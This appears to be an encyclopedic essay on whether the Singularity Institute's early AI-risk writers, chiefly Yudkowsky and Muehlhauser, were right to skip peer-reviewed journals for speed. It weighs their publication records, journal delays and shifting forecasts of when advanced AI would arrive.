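# Publication speed and urgency as a reason for early AI risk writers to skip journals

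## Who the early AI risk writers were and where they published

Between 2000 and the mid-2010s, a small group of writers who thought that highly capable AI could be catastrophic for humanity published most of their work outside academic journals, on mailing lists, websites and blogs and in papers from their own organisation. One reason they gave was speed. Journals took months or years to publish a paper, and the writers thought the problem could not wait. They also objected to the hours of work that journals required and to their small readership. Whether the argument from speed is sound depends on how soon advanced AI seemed likely to arrive, how slow journals really were, and what the writers did with the time they saved.

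### The organisations

The argument came mainly from the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was 20 and had been writing since 1996 about the "Singularity", roughly the point at which machines smarter than people take over the work of improving technology. In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was its name for the problem of building highly capable AI whose goals are good for people.

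That purpose probably shaped where the Institute published, whether or not it worried about delay. The Institute meant to build the system itself, so it needed programmers and donors more than citations. In an April 2003 update to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote of the need for "extremely bright programmers" and of his hope to attract them with a book on rationality.

The Institute kept its original name for twelve and a half years. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as MIRI (2013) announced.

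Luke Muehlhauser wrote down the case for speed. He came to the Singularity Institute in April 2011 as an unpaid visiting fellow, joined the staff as a researcher at the end of that summer, and was executive director from November 2011 until 2015. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded in December 2011, he said that his largest concern about the Institute had been how little it published in journals, but that he changed his mind once he learned the reasons. His account is therefore good evidence of how people at the Institute reasoned in 2011, but weaker evidence for 2001 or 2004, when Yudkowsky put out the Institute's first papers and Muehlhauser was not yet involved.

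A second organisation worked on some of the same questions from inside a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it lasted until 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a member who calls it neither unbiased nor complete, describes an early staff of three salaried researchers besides the director. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic papers, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters, and had 32 more journal papers in preparation.

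Those figures are only weak evidence that the Singularity Institute could have done the same, because few of the papers can have been about AI. For its first few years, the Oxford group worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had long discussed AI risk, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as final). Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. The group held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

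### The channels, in order of appearance

The earliest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, an email forum for people interested in radical future technology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, described its members as extremely intelligent, but reported repeated complaints about the list, the first being that members talked too little about what to do now. He had opened his own list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he posted a long strategy document, "The Plan to Singularity", to this list, to Extropians and to a third list. Email let him publish the plan at once, but by 1 September he had marked large parts of it obsolete.

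The SL4 mailing list followed in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about future technology is. SL4 had a moderator, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, meant more for advanced topics than for revisiting the basics. A moderator who keeps discussion on topic filters some of it, though far less than a reviewer who checks arguments. One early member recalls in the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that a main dispute on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad competence of a person, would be safe or dangerous by default.

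The Institute's website was online by September 2000, and the papers there carried version numbers, as software does. According to Timelines, version 0.9 of "Creating Friendly AI", the Institute's first long treatment of its central problem, came out on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for deriving an AI's goals from what people would want if they knew and understood more, appeared the same way.

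Blogs came next. Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future, opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Timelines credits Hanson with starting it, while Sandberg counts it among the outreach work of the Oxford institute, where Hanson was a research associate. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated there at length how fast a self-improving AI could gain in ability. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog seeded with his Overcoming Bias posts, in February 2009, and it became the main forum. The Institute both published and recruited there, and many of its visiting fellows first heard of the Institute through the site.

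Between the launches of the two blogs, Yudkowsky published three chapters in edited books, one in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, 2007) and two in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. A later volume, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer, 2013), has 20 chapters, four by researchers and associates of the Institute, as MIRI reported on its blog.

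The Singularity Institute adopted numbered technical reports last, although it had issued unreviewed working papers since 2001. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began a numbered series in 2008. According to its *Archived Papers* page, some papers were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" to justify journal publication, a reason unrelated to speed.

### Peer review, technical reports and preprints

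Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by outside experts before a journal, conference or edited book accepts it. At a journal, an editor first decides whether to send the manuscript out for review, and rejects many at this stage. For the rest, the editor looks for reviewers, usually two or three specialists who work unpaid and fit the job around their own research. Each writes a report, and the editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. An author asked for changes revises the paper and replies to the reports, and the same reviewers may assess it again. After acceptance, the publisher edits and typesets the text, which may still have to wait for a place in an issue. An author whose paper is rejected can submit it to another journal, where the process starts again. Conferences usually run a single round of review with fixed dates, so authors know roughly when they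 will get a decision. The editors of a book may send chapters to outside readers or judge them on their own, and the book cannot be printed until the last chapter is in.

An organisation releases a technical report under its own name, often with a number, without going through a journal. It does whatever internal checking it chooses. The Institute's working papers are technical reports. A preprint is a paper made public by its authors before, or without, formal publication, either on a personal website, as Bostrom did, or in an open repository such as arXiv, which mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists use. Both technical reports and preprints can still appear in a journal later. MIRI issued a survey of responses to AI risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it afterwards.

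### Four things that "speed" can mean

People who complain that journals are slow may have any of four quantities in mind.

- Time to first public version runs from the moment an author has an idea to the earliest dated text from which an outsider could learn it. The text may be a post, a report or a preprint.
- Time to acceptance runs from submission to the editor's decision to take the paper. From that day the author can cite it as forthcoming.
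- Time to formal publication, or publication delay, runs from submission to the appearance of the finished paper in a journal, proceedings volume or book.
- Author time is the number of working hours that go into formatting, submission and revision.

The first three are calendar time and the last is labour, and either can be long when the other is short. A manuscript may sit in a reviewer's inbox for half a year while its author works on something else, or it may come back in three weeks and need a month of rewriting. In 2011, Muehlhauser listed the hours of revision and the wait for publication as separate reasons to avoid journals.

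Yudkowsky announced a draft of his chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" on the SL4 mailing list on 7 April 2002, and the book that contains it came out in 2007. Anyone on the list could therefore read the argument about five years before it was formally published. A slow publisher delays the first public version only if the author keeps the text private until publication.

Ideas can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to journals. In December 2011 Muehlhauser estimated that the Institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done. Some of that material was in blog posts, where outsiders could find it, but some was still in emails and people's heads because there were too few people to write it up.

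### The Institute's publication record up to 2011

In March 2011, a month before he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, which he thought almost unique for a ten-year-old research institute. The publication list on MIRI's website supports his claim, since none of its 23 items dated 2001 to 2011 is a journal article.

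| Years | Working papers | Book chapters | Papers in conference proceedings | Papers presented at conferences only | Preprints | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007–2008 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The list leaves out some early web documents, such as "Coding a Transhuman AI" from 2000, so it undercounts informal work. It is unlikely to leave out journal articles, since the organisation was under criticism for its lack of them and had good reason to list any it had.

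Work that did not appear in journals could still receive outside scrutiny. More than half of the items are book chapters or papers in conference proceedings, which normally go through some selection, though it is often lighter than a journal's and may be based on an abstract alone. Seven of the nine proceedings papers and all three chapters already existed when Muehlhauser wrote his post. Yudkowsky wrote his chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2005, but a major academic press did not publish the book until 2008.

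The list has only five items from the eight years to the end of 2008, all by Yudkowsky alone. The other 18 date from 2009, 2010 and 2011, when Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon, Kaj Sotala and others were writing for the Institute, sometimes with co-authors from Oxford. For most of the decade, then, the Institute's publication policy was in effect Yudkowsky's own habit of posting his drafts and moving on to other work.

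The Institute's first three journal articles appeared in 2012. Shulman and Bostrom published a paper on evolutionary arguments about the difficulty of AI in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and Sotala published two papers, one with a co-author, in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The Institute published in journals even though its director argued against putting much effort into them.

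The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) claimed "30+ research papers", which fits the 31 items on the publication list by then. It also claimed dozens more original research articles on LessWrong. The table above excludes those articles and the hundreds of posts that Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed.

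## The argument from speed, as its authors put it in 2011

### From March to April

When Luke Muehlhauser first wrote about journals, he wanted the Singularity Institute (SIAI) to publish in them. In March 2011, before he had any position there, he posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* on LessWrong and gave four reasons. Donors who know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article would take the Institute more seriously. Its views would seem less cultish. Its staff could answer elementary questions by pointing to short papers with proper references. Able people who read journals might start to work on Friendly AI. After a reader objected that he had left out the main purpose of publishing, he added a fifth reason, to invite criticism.

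The March post already discussed time, but as the labour that journal papers require. Muehlhauser granted that the Institute's researchers could work "more quickly" if they did not have to read hundreds of papers, most of them useless in his view, and then write in the style that journals expect. He did not seem troubled by delays before publication. His plan allowed a month or two for philosophers to comment on a draft before the author submitted it. In notes below the post, he advised authors to look up turnaround times when they chose a journal, so he treated slowness as a reason to prefer one journal to another.

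Muehlhauser also had an argument about delay that favoured journals. He had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, and he judged that on the most important issues the field had not yet reached the position Yudkowsky held in about 2001. He thought one cause might be that the Institute had never presented its work in the field's own language and journals. If he was right, ten years of informal publication had failed to reach the academics closest to the subject, and a journal's two-year delay would have been short by comparison. His estimate of Yudkowsky's lead was partisan, since he already found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing. One reader doubted the explanation, because *Time* magazine had mentioned Friendly AI and any curious specialist could have looked it up. Muehlhauser replied that academics have far more to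 read than they have time for, and that many use peer review as a filter.

He reversed his advice within weeks. On 10 April 2011, after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. This first statement of his case against journals is little more than a list of four points, with no figures and almost no examples. When a reader asked whether he would argue for the points as fully as he had argued the opposite case, he said he probably would not take the time. Another reader asked whether the points were new to him or had only become more persuasive, and he said it was both.

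Delay was not among the four points, but a reader raised it in the comments, calling journal publication "extremely slow" and linking to figures for several journals. Based on those figures, the reader put the average delay at well over a year and close to two. The reader was advising people who read research, who would learn of new results up to two years late if they refused to read unpublished work, and it does not follow that authors should avoid journals.

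### The answers of December 2011

On 10 December 2011, Muehlhauser gave delay as a reason of his own for not publishing in journals, in video answers he recorded as the Institute's new executive director. A LessWrong user called quartz had asked what he would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He first took this as a complaint about the lack of journal articles and replied by recounting his two posts. He presented the reasons against journals as the same ones from April, although the list had changed.

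| Reason against journals | April 2011 | December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Readership | Articles on websites drew more attention and did more good than journal versions | More people read blog posts and preprints than journals |
| Author time | Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise | Most of the hours come after acceptance and go into "tweaking" |
| Reviewers | Journals dislike novelty and reviewers are biased | Much the same |
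| Collaboration | It is easier to work with established academics | Absent |
| Delay | Absent | "4 months to 2 years" |

Delay was the last item on the new list, yet Muehlhauser relied on it heavily. He repeated the range of four months to two years twice more, and asked why anyone trying to solve hard problems would accept such a wait. He argued that academics who want tenure have to publish in journals because the system works that way, but that the Institute wanted to solve problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy quickly. He cited the Polymath Project as a model, in which mathematicians worked together on an unsolved problem in the comments of a blog. He gave no source for the range and did not explain when the wait starts or ends.

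His remark about author time is odd as worded, since the heavy revision normally comes before acceptance. He had admitted in March that he had never published in a philosophy journal, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The complaint makes sense if he meant the hours that follow submission, which he put at "dozens and dozens and dozens".

Muehlhauser was arguing about priorities and did not propose giving up journals. He said that most of what the Institute published should be blog posts and working papers, but that it would sometimes be worth turning a working paper into a journal article if the effort and delay were not too great. He was also glad when other people published on these subjects in journals, because prestige draws attention to neglected topics. In June 2012 he wrote that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts.

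One reader, not wholly convinced, asked where the progress was if the Institute cared so much about solving problems. The same reader thought Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, was a step in the right direction and would benefit from the rigour of journal submission. Muehlhauser largely agreed. He said he talked "almost non-stop" inside the Institute about the need to publish its research, and that the shortage of publications might be the real reason many people doubted the organisation.

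Quartz wanted to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, and feared that it would never exist unless good enough research began soon. He had not been asking about journals in particular. He was in a hurry too, and concluded from this that the Institute needed to be more rigorous.

### What Muehlhauser's colleagues thought

Yudkowsky had spoken about both urgency and academic papers two years earlier, in another set of video answers. He filmed them on 11 December 2009, according to the post that published them, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In the written version, *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he calls the present "crunch time for the entire human species" and compares it to the last hour of study before a final exam. Asked how readers could help, he mentioned that the Institute hoped to push to get some work published in academia.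 Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, and the researcher Anna Salamon would be in charge of that effort, not Yudkowsky himself.

Despite its sense of urgency, the Institute had evidently not given up on academic publication. In the same answers, Yudkowsky said that papers attract attention, which brings in money, and raise the profile of the subject, so that some very intelligent people consider working on it. He did not expect the research itself to happen through papers, because he thought it would ultimately come down to a very small group working together. On that view, a slow journal delays recruitment and fundraising but not the research, which continues in private.

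He also had a more personal reason to prefer blogs. When he worked on a book or other long piece without having to post every day, he became "very slow, unacceptably slow even". He had dealt with this by posting daily on Overcoming Bias. Blogging was faster for him because it made him write at all, which even a journal with instant review would not have done.

When Muehlhauser made his case for journals in March 2011, Yudkowsky answered in the comments and did not mention delay. He wrote that the audience that mattered was the general public and competent researchers in artificial general intelligence, not philosophers. He suspected that after publishing a paper in a philosophy journal, he would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas. He also said that only he and Carl Shulman could write the papers, and that he was busy with a book. Muehlhauser replied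 that the AI researchers Yudkowsky had in mind read journals too, and named *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*.

Shulman seems to have agreed with the position Muehlhauser took in March. In a comment under the April post, a writer who is probably Shulman says he favours publishing in mainstream venues. He had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, which he described as the second-ranked philosophy department in the world. The student named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" as inspirations, and discussed Yudkowsky the most. The dissertation is a good example of an unreviewed web document reaching an academic, but this took about ten years, and the commenter still wanted the Institute to submit papers.

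People inside the Institute disagreed about whether journals reached the right readers and whether they were worth the staff's hours. In these exchanges, Muehlhauser was the only staff member who gave the publication delay as a reason to avoid journals, and he did so only in December.

### How much weight speed carried

Calendar delay alone would hardly have kept anyone away from journals. If journals had been just as slow but had required no extra work, the Institute could have posted each paper on its website, submitted it the same day and forgotten about it. Even if journals had published every accepted paper within a week, the Institute would probably have published much as it did. Authors would still have had to read the literature and adopt its vocabulary, reviewers would still have disliked strange ideas, and Yudkowsky would still have thought philosophers the wrong audience.

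Author time is a stronger reason, because time spent on a bibliography is taken from research even if the paper is already online. This also affects speed in a wider sense, since a small staff that spends its hours on revision will solve fewer problems in a year. The strength of this reason depends on how much extra work a journal version takes compared with a careful working paper. A reader asked for that figure in April, but Muehlhauser never supplied one.

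A large online readership is not a reason to skip journals if an author can also publish in them. Muehlhauser's own example was Bostrom, whose preprints had many readers, but a commenter pointed out that those preprints had presumably later appeared in journals.

The reviewers' dislike of unusual ideas adds to the delay. As Muehlhauser had noted in March, most journals consider only papers that no other journal is considering. If two journals reject a paper, its author therefore has to wait through three reviews in a row. An unconventional paper by someone without a university post could easily take longer to publish than the average paper in the journal that finally accepts it.

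Speed was a late addition to Muehlhauser's list and probably a minor motive for the Institute's habits, which were ten years old by the time he defended them. But it made his other complaints more serious. Many academics complain about wasted hours and narrow-minded reviewers but keep submitting papers. Muehlhauser could argue that the Institute should act on the same complaints because it had less time.

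### The argument in five premises

Muehlhauser never set the argument out formally. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The problem is urgent.
2. Journals add a long delay.
3. Informal routes avoid that delay.
4. Earlier release brings earlier progress.
5. Peer review adds too little to make up for the wait.

These premises imply that the Institute should publish most of its work informally. Each can be more or less true, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of them.

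The argument from urgency requires advanced AI to be close enough that a delay of months would change what researchers can finish before it arrives. A two-year delay would take up a fifth of a decade but only a fifteenth of thirty years. Muehlhauser gave no date when he discussed journals. Yudkowsky allowed that crunch time might last "a decade, or 30 years", and when a questioner asked him for an estimate he declined, adding only that he was not acting as if "we can safely take until 2050". The belief in urgency was at least open to evidence, since Muehlhauser said that the Institute would change its plans considerably if discoveries showed that AI was unlikely to arrive soon and that catastrophic biological terrorism was only a decade or two away.

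His range for the delay is wide, from four months to two years. The argument holds only if the longer delays, including time lost to rejections, were typical of the journals that would have accepted the Institute's papers. If four months was normal, an author would lose very little by waiting for a journal.

Informal publication avoids the delay only if someone writes the post or report promptly and the right people find it. The Institute was short of writers. The premise also depends on authors having to choose between journals and informal publication. A reader of the December answers asked why the Institute could not put its papers on its own website before the journals printed them.

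Earlier release helps only if other people use the work in the months before a journal would have printed it. The gain is largest in serial research, where each step needs the result of the one before. If every step waited a year for a journal, five steps would lose five years, almost all of which the researchers could save by exchanging drafts.

Yudkowsky also worried that earlier release might do harm. In his video answers, he argued that once an understanding of intelligence became widespread, somebody would use it to build a simpler AI that destroyed the world, so only a small, trustworthy group should have it. He preferred not to talk about most of the real progress he had made on Friendly AI; the main exception was timeless decision theory, which he had posted to LessWrong. Muehlhauser also did not want a textbook to explain how to build highly dangerous systems. The argument from speed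 therefore applies only to work the Institute was willing to publish, since journals could not delay work it meant to keep private.

The value of waiting for review depends on what the author would otherwise miss. One commenter in April wrote that revision usually turns a "pretty good" paper into a really good one, and that reviewers stop authors from making unreasonable claims or describing earlier work selectively. In March, Muehlhauser had gone through "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" as a philosophy journal might, and pointed out that Yudkowsky used "extrapolate" for two different things. One is working out what a person would choose with better information. Someone who picks box A because they wrongly think it holds a diamond would choose a different box but still want the diamond. The other is working out what a person would want if they grew wiser, which may be something other than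 diamonds. Philosophers distinguish these cases, and a reviewer who knew their work would probably have asked Yudkowsky to do the same in 2004. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky accepted that the distinction was useful but thought the paper did not go into enough detail to need it.

The Institute did some checking of its own. In December, a reader suggested that it set up an internal review network with the Future of Humanity Institute and others. Someone, probably Muehlhauser, replied that the Institute already did this, partly through its research associates. Such reviewers are quick and know the subject, but they are more likely than a stranger to share the author's assumptions, and their approval counts for less with an academic who has never heard of the Institute.

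## How soon the writers expected advanced AI

Between 1999 and 2013, writers at the Institute gave many dates for the arrival of advanced AI. At first they expected it in about ten years, but by 2013 they expected it at some point in the next century, and their reason for hurrying had also changed.

### A target of 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for finishing a self-improving AI. He thought AI would probably arrive in about 2020 if nobody made a special effort. But he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) in about 2010, and he feared that armies would soon use it in a war that could kill everyone. He thought an AI smarter than people could prevent this, so he wanted somebody to build the AI first.

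He found the target by comparing "Current Rate No Singularity" dates, the years in which technologies would each arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no other technology on his list came first. For nanotechnology, he started from Eric Drexler's 1995 forecast of 2015 and adjusted it for later news. This gave him a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After some reported breakthroughs, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. His date for AI was 2020, so AI had to come ten years early to arrive before nanotechnology. He thought this was feasible because extra investment speeds up AI research fairly easily. He saw no hope for uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, which he dated to 2040.

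The 2010 date was conditional. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the email announcing the Plan, Yudkowsky gave 2010 as the target "assuming we get started soon". In the Plan itself, he wrote that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly than he feared, and that the project could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. He called his dates best guesses. He was more definite about the danger, and expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. But he admitted that he found it hard to picture the course of events and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through.

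Under this plan, the Institute had ten years to raise money, hire programmers and write software. Yudkowsky described websites and articles as the main way to get started, because volunteers could write them without using the Institute's resources.

### How the date moved to 2008

By 2001 the Institute expected its AI to surpass human intelligence "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It added in the next sentence that this was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the estimate in a critical essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022).

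Yudkowsky explained the change that January, after Jim Fehlinger, a fellow subscriber to the mailing list, remarked that Yudkowsky's date had gone from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he answered that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date, mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of linked computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that the brain's components run at only about 200 cycles a second, so it needs enormous numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip does one step at a time. He added that nanotechnology had moved faster than he expected, and that he now asked himself when he would have to act to finish something before the Singularity.

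The cut in the estimated computing power required could by itself explain most of the change. Yudkowsky had earlier estimated that computers would match the brain, at 10^17 operations per second, in 2025. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold cut in the requirement brings the date forward about fifteen years, to 2010, and a ten-thousandfold cut brings it forward about twenty, to 2005. His email did not include this calculation, but the results almost exactly match the dates he was using.

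The argument about the brain had not been peer-reviewed. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked for a write-up, evidence and "hopefully some peer-review". Yudkowsky replied the next day that she was welcome to write it up and send it to a journal. He said his own responsibility was to make his best guess from the best argument he had, "whether peer-reviewed or not". This is a reasonable answer from someone who has to decide what to do this year and needs a date to plan around. But it meant that the case for haste depended on an unreviewed figure, and a neuroscientist might have quickly found fault with it. The Institute was also a long way from building anything. In the same email, Yudkowsky wrote that it was waiting for tax-exempt status and would then have to finish the design, find money and hire engineers before work could start.

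### From a date to a range

Yudkowsky later disowned these forecasts. On his personal website he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. By then his reason for hurrying had also changed. In 2000 he wanted AI to come sooner because he saw nanotechnology as the main danger. He later decided that AI would itself be a disaster unless somebody first solved the problem of Friendly AI, so he no longer wanted it to come early and instead wanted to finish the safety research before someone else built the AI.

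The dates became much vaguer. In 2009, Yudkowsky spoke of a "crunch time" of ten or thirty years, but he also told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in a filmed conversation that year that he expected people to build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote only that AI of broadly human level might arrive "in this century". They published their outline, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in January 2011, three months before Muehlhauser posted his reasons for avoiding journals.

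In *When Will AI Be Created?*, which MIRI posted in May 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. He thought that this limited his expectations "quite a lot", but someone who put the chance of AI before 2043 at 65% and someone who put it at 5% could both follow the rule. The first person would have far more reason to mind a long wait at a journal.

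The Institute's researchers disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, Carl Shulman put his median estimate, the year by which he thought AI was as likely as not to arrive, near the end of the century. Asked for a figure, he averaged his last several predictions and got 2083. He argued that software for games, speech and vision was improving no faster than before, and that hardware progress would probably slow once the parts on a chip reached the size of atoms. Yudkowsky called this view "enormously optimistic" and said it fell outside the range he had thought his colleagues shared. Another participant was puzzled that a group so concerned with the date had never agreed on an estimate. Shulman is probably also the colleague who supported mainstream publication in April 2011. That would fit with his later date, though one person's views cannot show that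 people with later dates liked journals better.

| Written | Writer | Estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | 2020 as the most realistic date | About 20 |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky | Target of 2010, preferably 2005; about 2020 without a special effort | 5 to 20 |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | 4 to 19 |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky | One to ten decades | 10 to 100 |
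| January 2011 | Salamon and Bostrom | Possibly this century | Up to 90 |
| May 2013 | Muehlhauser | No confidence in less than 30 years or in more than 100 | Open |
| 2013 | Shulman | Median of 2083 | 70 |

The Institute began publishing on its website when its founders expected AI within about ten years. When Muehlhauser defended the practice in 2011, he and his colleagues were using estimates of AI's arrival that spanned most of a century. They still felt a sense of urgency, but they needed a reason for it other than the original dates.

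### A near deadline and a long problem

People may be in a hurry because the deadline is close, or because the work will take nearly all the time they have, even if the deadline is far off. In both cases, the urgency depends on the margin between the time left and the shortest time in which anyone could finish. A problem that takes at least two years to solve is urgent if AI is three years away, and one that takes at least forty is just as urgent if AI is forty-one years away.

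Yudkowsky was impatient with slow research even where there was no deadline. In his short story *The Failures of Eld Science* (2008), a teacher in an imagined society asks five students why twentieth-century physicists went wrong about quantum mechanics for over thirty years. One student suggests that they had no practical need for the answer, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb. The teacher likes the suggestion, but the answer he had in mind is that the physicists thought it acceptable to spend thirty years on a problem. He also blames grant agencies that took six months to review a proposal.

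He then works out how fast they might have gone. A month has 28,800 waking minutes. If an original thought takes five minutes, one person can have 5,760 of them in a month, and he doubts that any single problem needs so many. At the end of the lesson he sets a problem due the next day, which gives each student 480 minutes, or 96 thoughts. The five students can have 480 thoughts between them, but if each thought depends on the one before, the chain cannot be longer than 96, however many students join in.

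The story is a poor guide to how long real research takes, because the teacher assumes that the scientists already have all the evidence they need and only have to think. It also isn't an attack on journals. One student mentions grant proposals and the pressure to publish thirty papers a year, but dismisses these as a "generic obstacle". Still, the story suggests that Yudkowsky would have disliked a two-year wait regardless of when he expected AI to arrive.

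Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether a poorer world would be safer (FAI is Friendly AI). He still thought, as a first approximation, that economic growth was a huge part of human welfare. But he believed that Friendly AI depended on mathematical insights that build on one another, while people who did not care about safety could put together an AI from many separate pieces and make up for weak ideas with computing power. He therefore thought that more researchers and better computers would help those people more. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to the post, quotes his view that higher growth "speeds up time and this is not a good thing".

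Suppose, for example, that an AI project and a Friendly AI project would each take one person 40 years. The AI project has 4 years of work that must be done in sequence and 36 that any number of people can share, while the Friendly AI project has 20 of each. With ten people on each, the AI project takes 7.6 years and the Friendly AI project takes 22. With a hundred, they take 4.4 and 20.2 years. The extra people save the AI project more than three years but the Friendly AI project less than two, so safety falls further behind.

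The argument depends on Friendly AI research being more serial than other AI research. One reader asked whether friendly and unfriendly AIs would use the same methods and differ only in their goals. If so, both would require most of the same discoveries, and Friendly AI would need extra work only on goals. Another commenter in the thread, apparently Yudkowsky, guessed the odds that Friendly AI contains serial problems at between two to one and four to one, when hardly anyone had yet worked in the field.

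The case against journals needs only the weaker assumption that work on Friendly AI is serial, with each step depending on the one before. Waiting for a journal at every step slows that work whether or not other AI research is serial too. But mistakes also do more damage in a long series of steps, because an error in the second step can spoil all the steps that follow. Researchers doing serial work therefore have good reason to have an outsider check the early steps, even if that takes a few months.

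Yudkowsky's urgency still depended largely on when he expected advanced AI, because he did not think the chain was so long that any deadline would be tight. In his 2013 exchange with Shulman, he wrote that if he expected it near the end of the century he would "breathe a huge sigh of relief". He would put most of his time and money into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches people to reason better. He might still work on Friendly AI, but he would write "mostly with an eye to my successors". An author who writes for successors has time to wait for a journal, and may well prefer one, since journals keep papers in circulation long after a mailing list has closed.

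### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel revisited Yudkowsky's early forecasts because many people were relying on his judgement about AI risk. He granted that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about the subject than anyone else, but argued that people should defer to him no more than to any other intelligent person who had thought about it a lot. Garfinkel considered two of the predictions clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and, by default, human extinction soon after. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI smarter than people, probably by about 2010. Garfinkel also quoted a recruitment page to show that in about 2005, several years after the writings Yudkowsky has disowned, Yudkowsky still thought a very small team might build such an AI.

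Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were "cherry-picked" to be unfavourable to Yudkowsky, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something.

Commenters replied sharply. One compared the 1999 forecast to an old high-school essay, pointed to the words "only a guess", and read the range of 2005 to 2020 as one that Yudkowsky expected to be right about 70% of the time. This commenter considered AI by 2020 an aggressive but sensible forecast in 2000, since progress in chips could have sped up and more talented people could have entered the field. Another argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, because only people who make no large claims can avoid one. Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds found an organisation and devote years to it because they expect a new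 technology to kill everyone within a decade. He accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but did not think that this made Yudkowsky's probabilities more reliable.

The words "only a guess" are a fair defence of the Institute's published estimate, but a weaker defence of Yudkowsky's emails from the same period. In January 2001 he told Fehlinger that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that he could "rely on it", which left little room for error.

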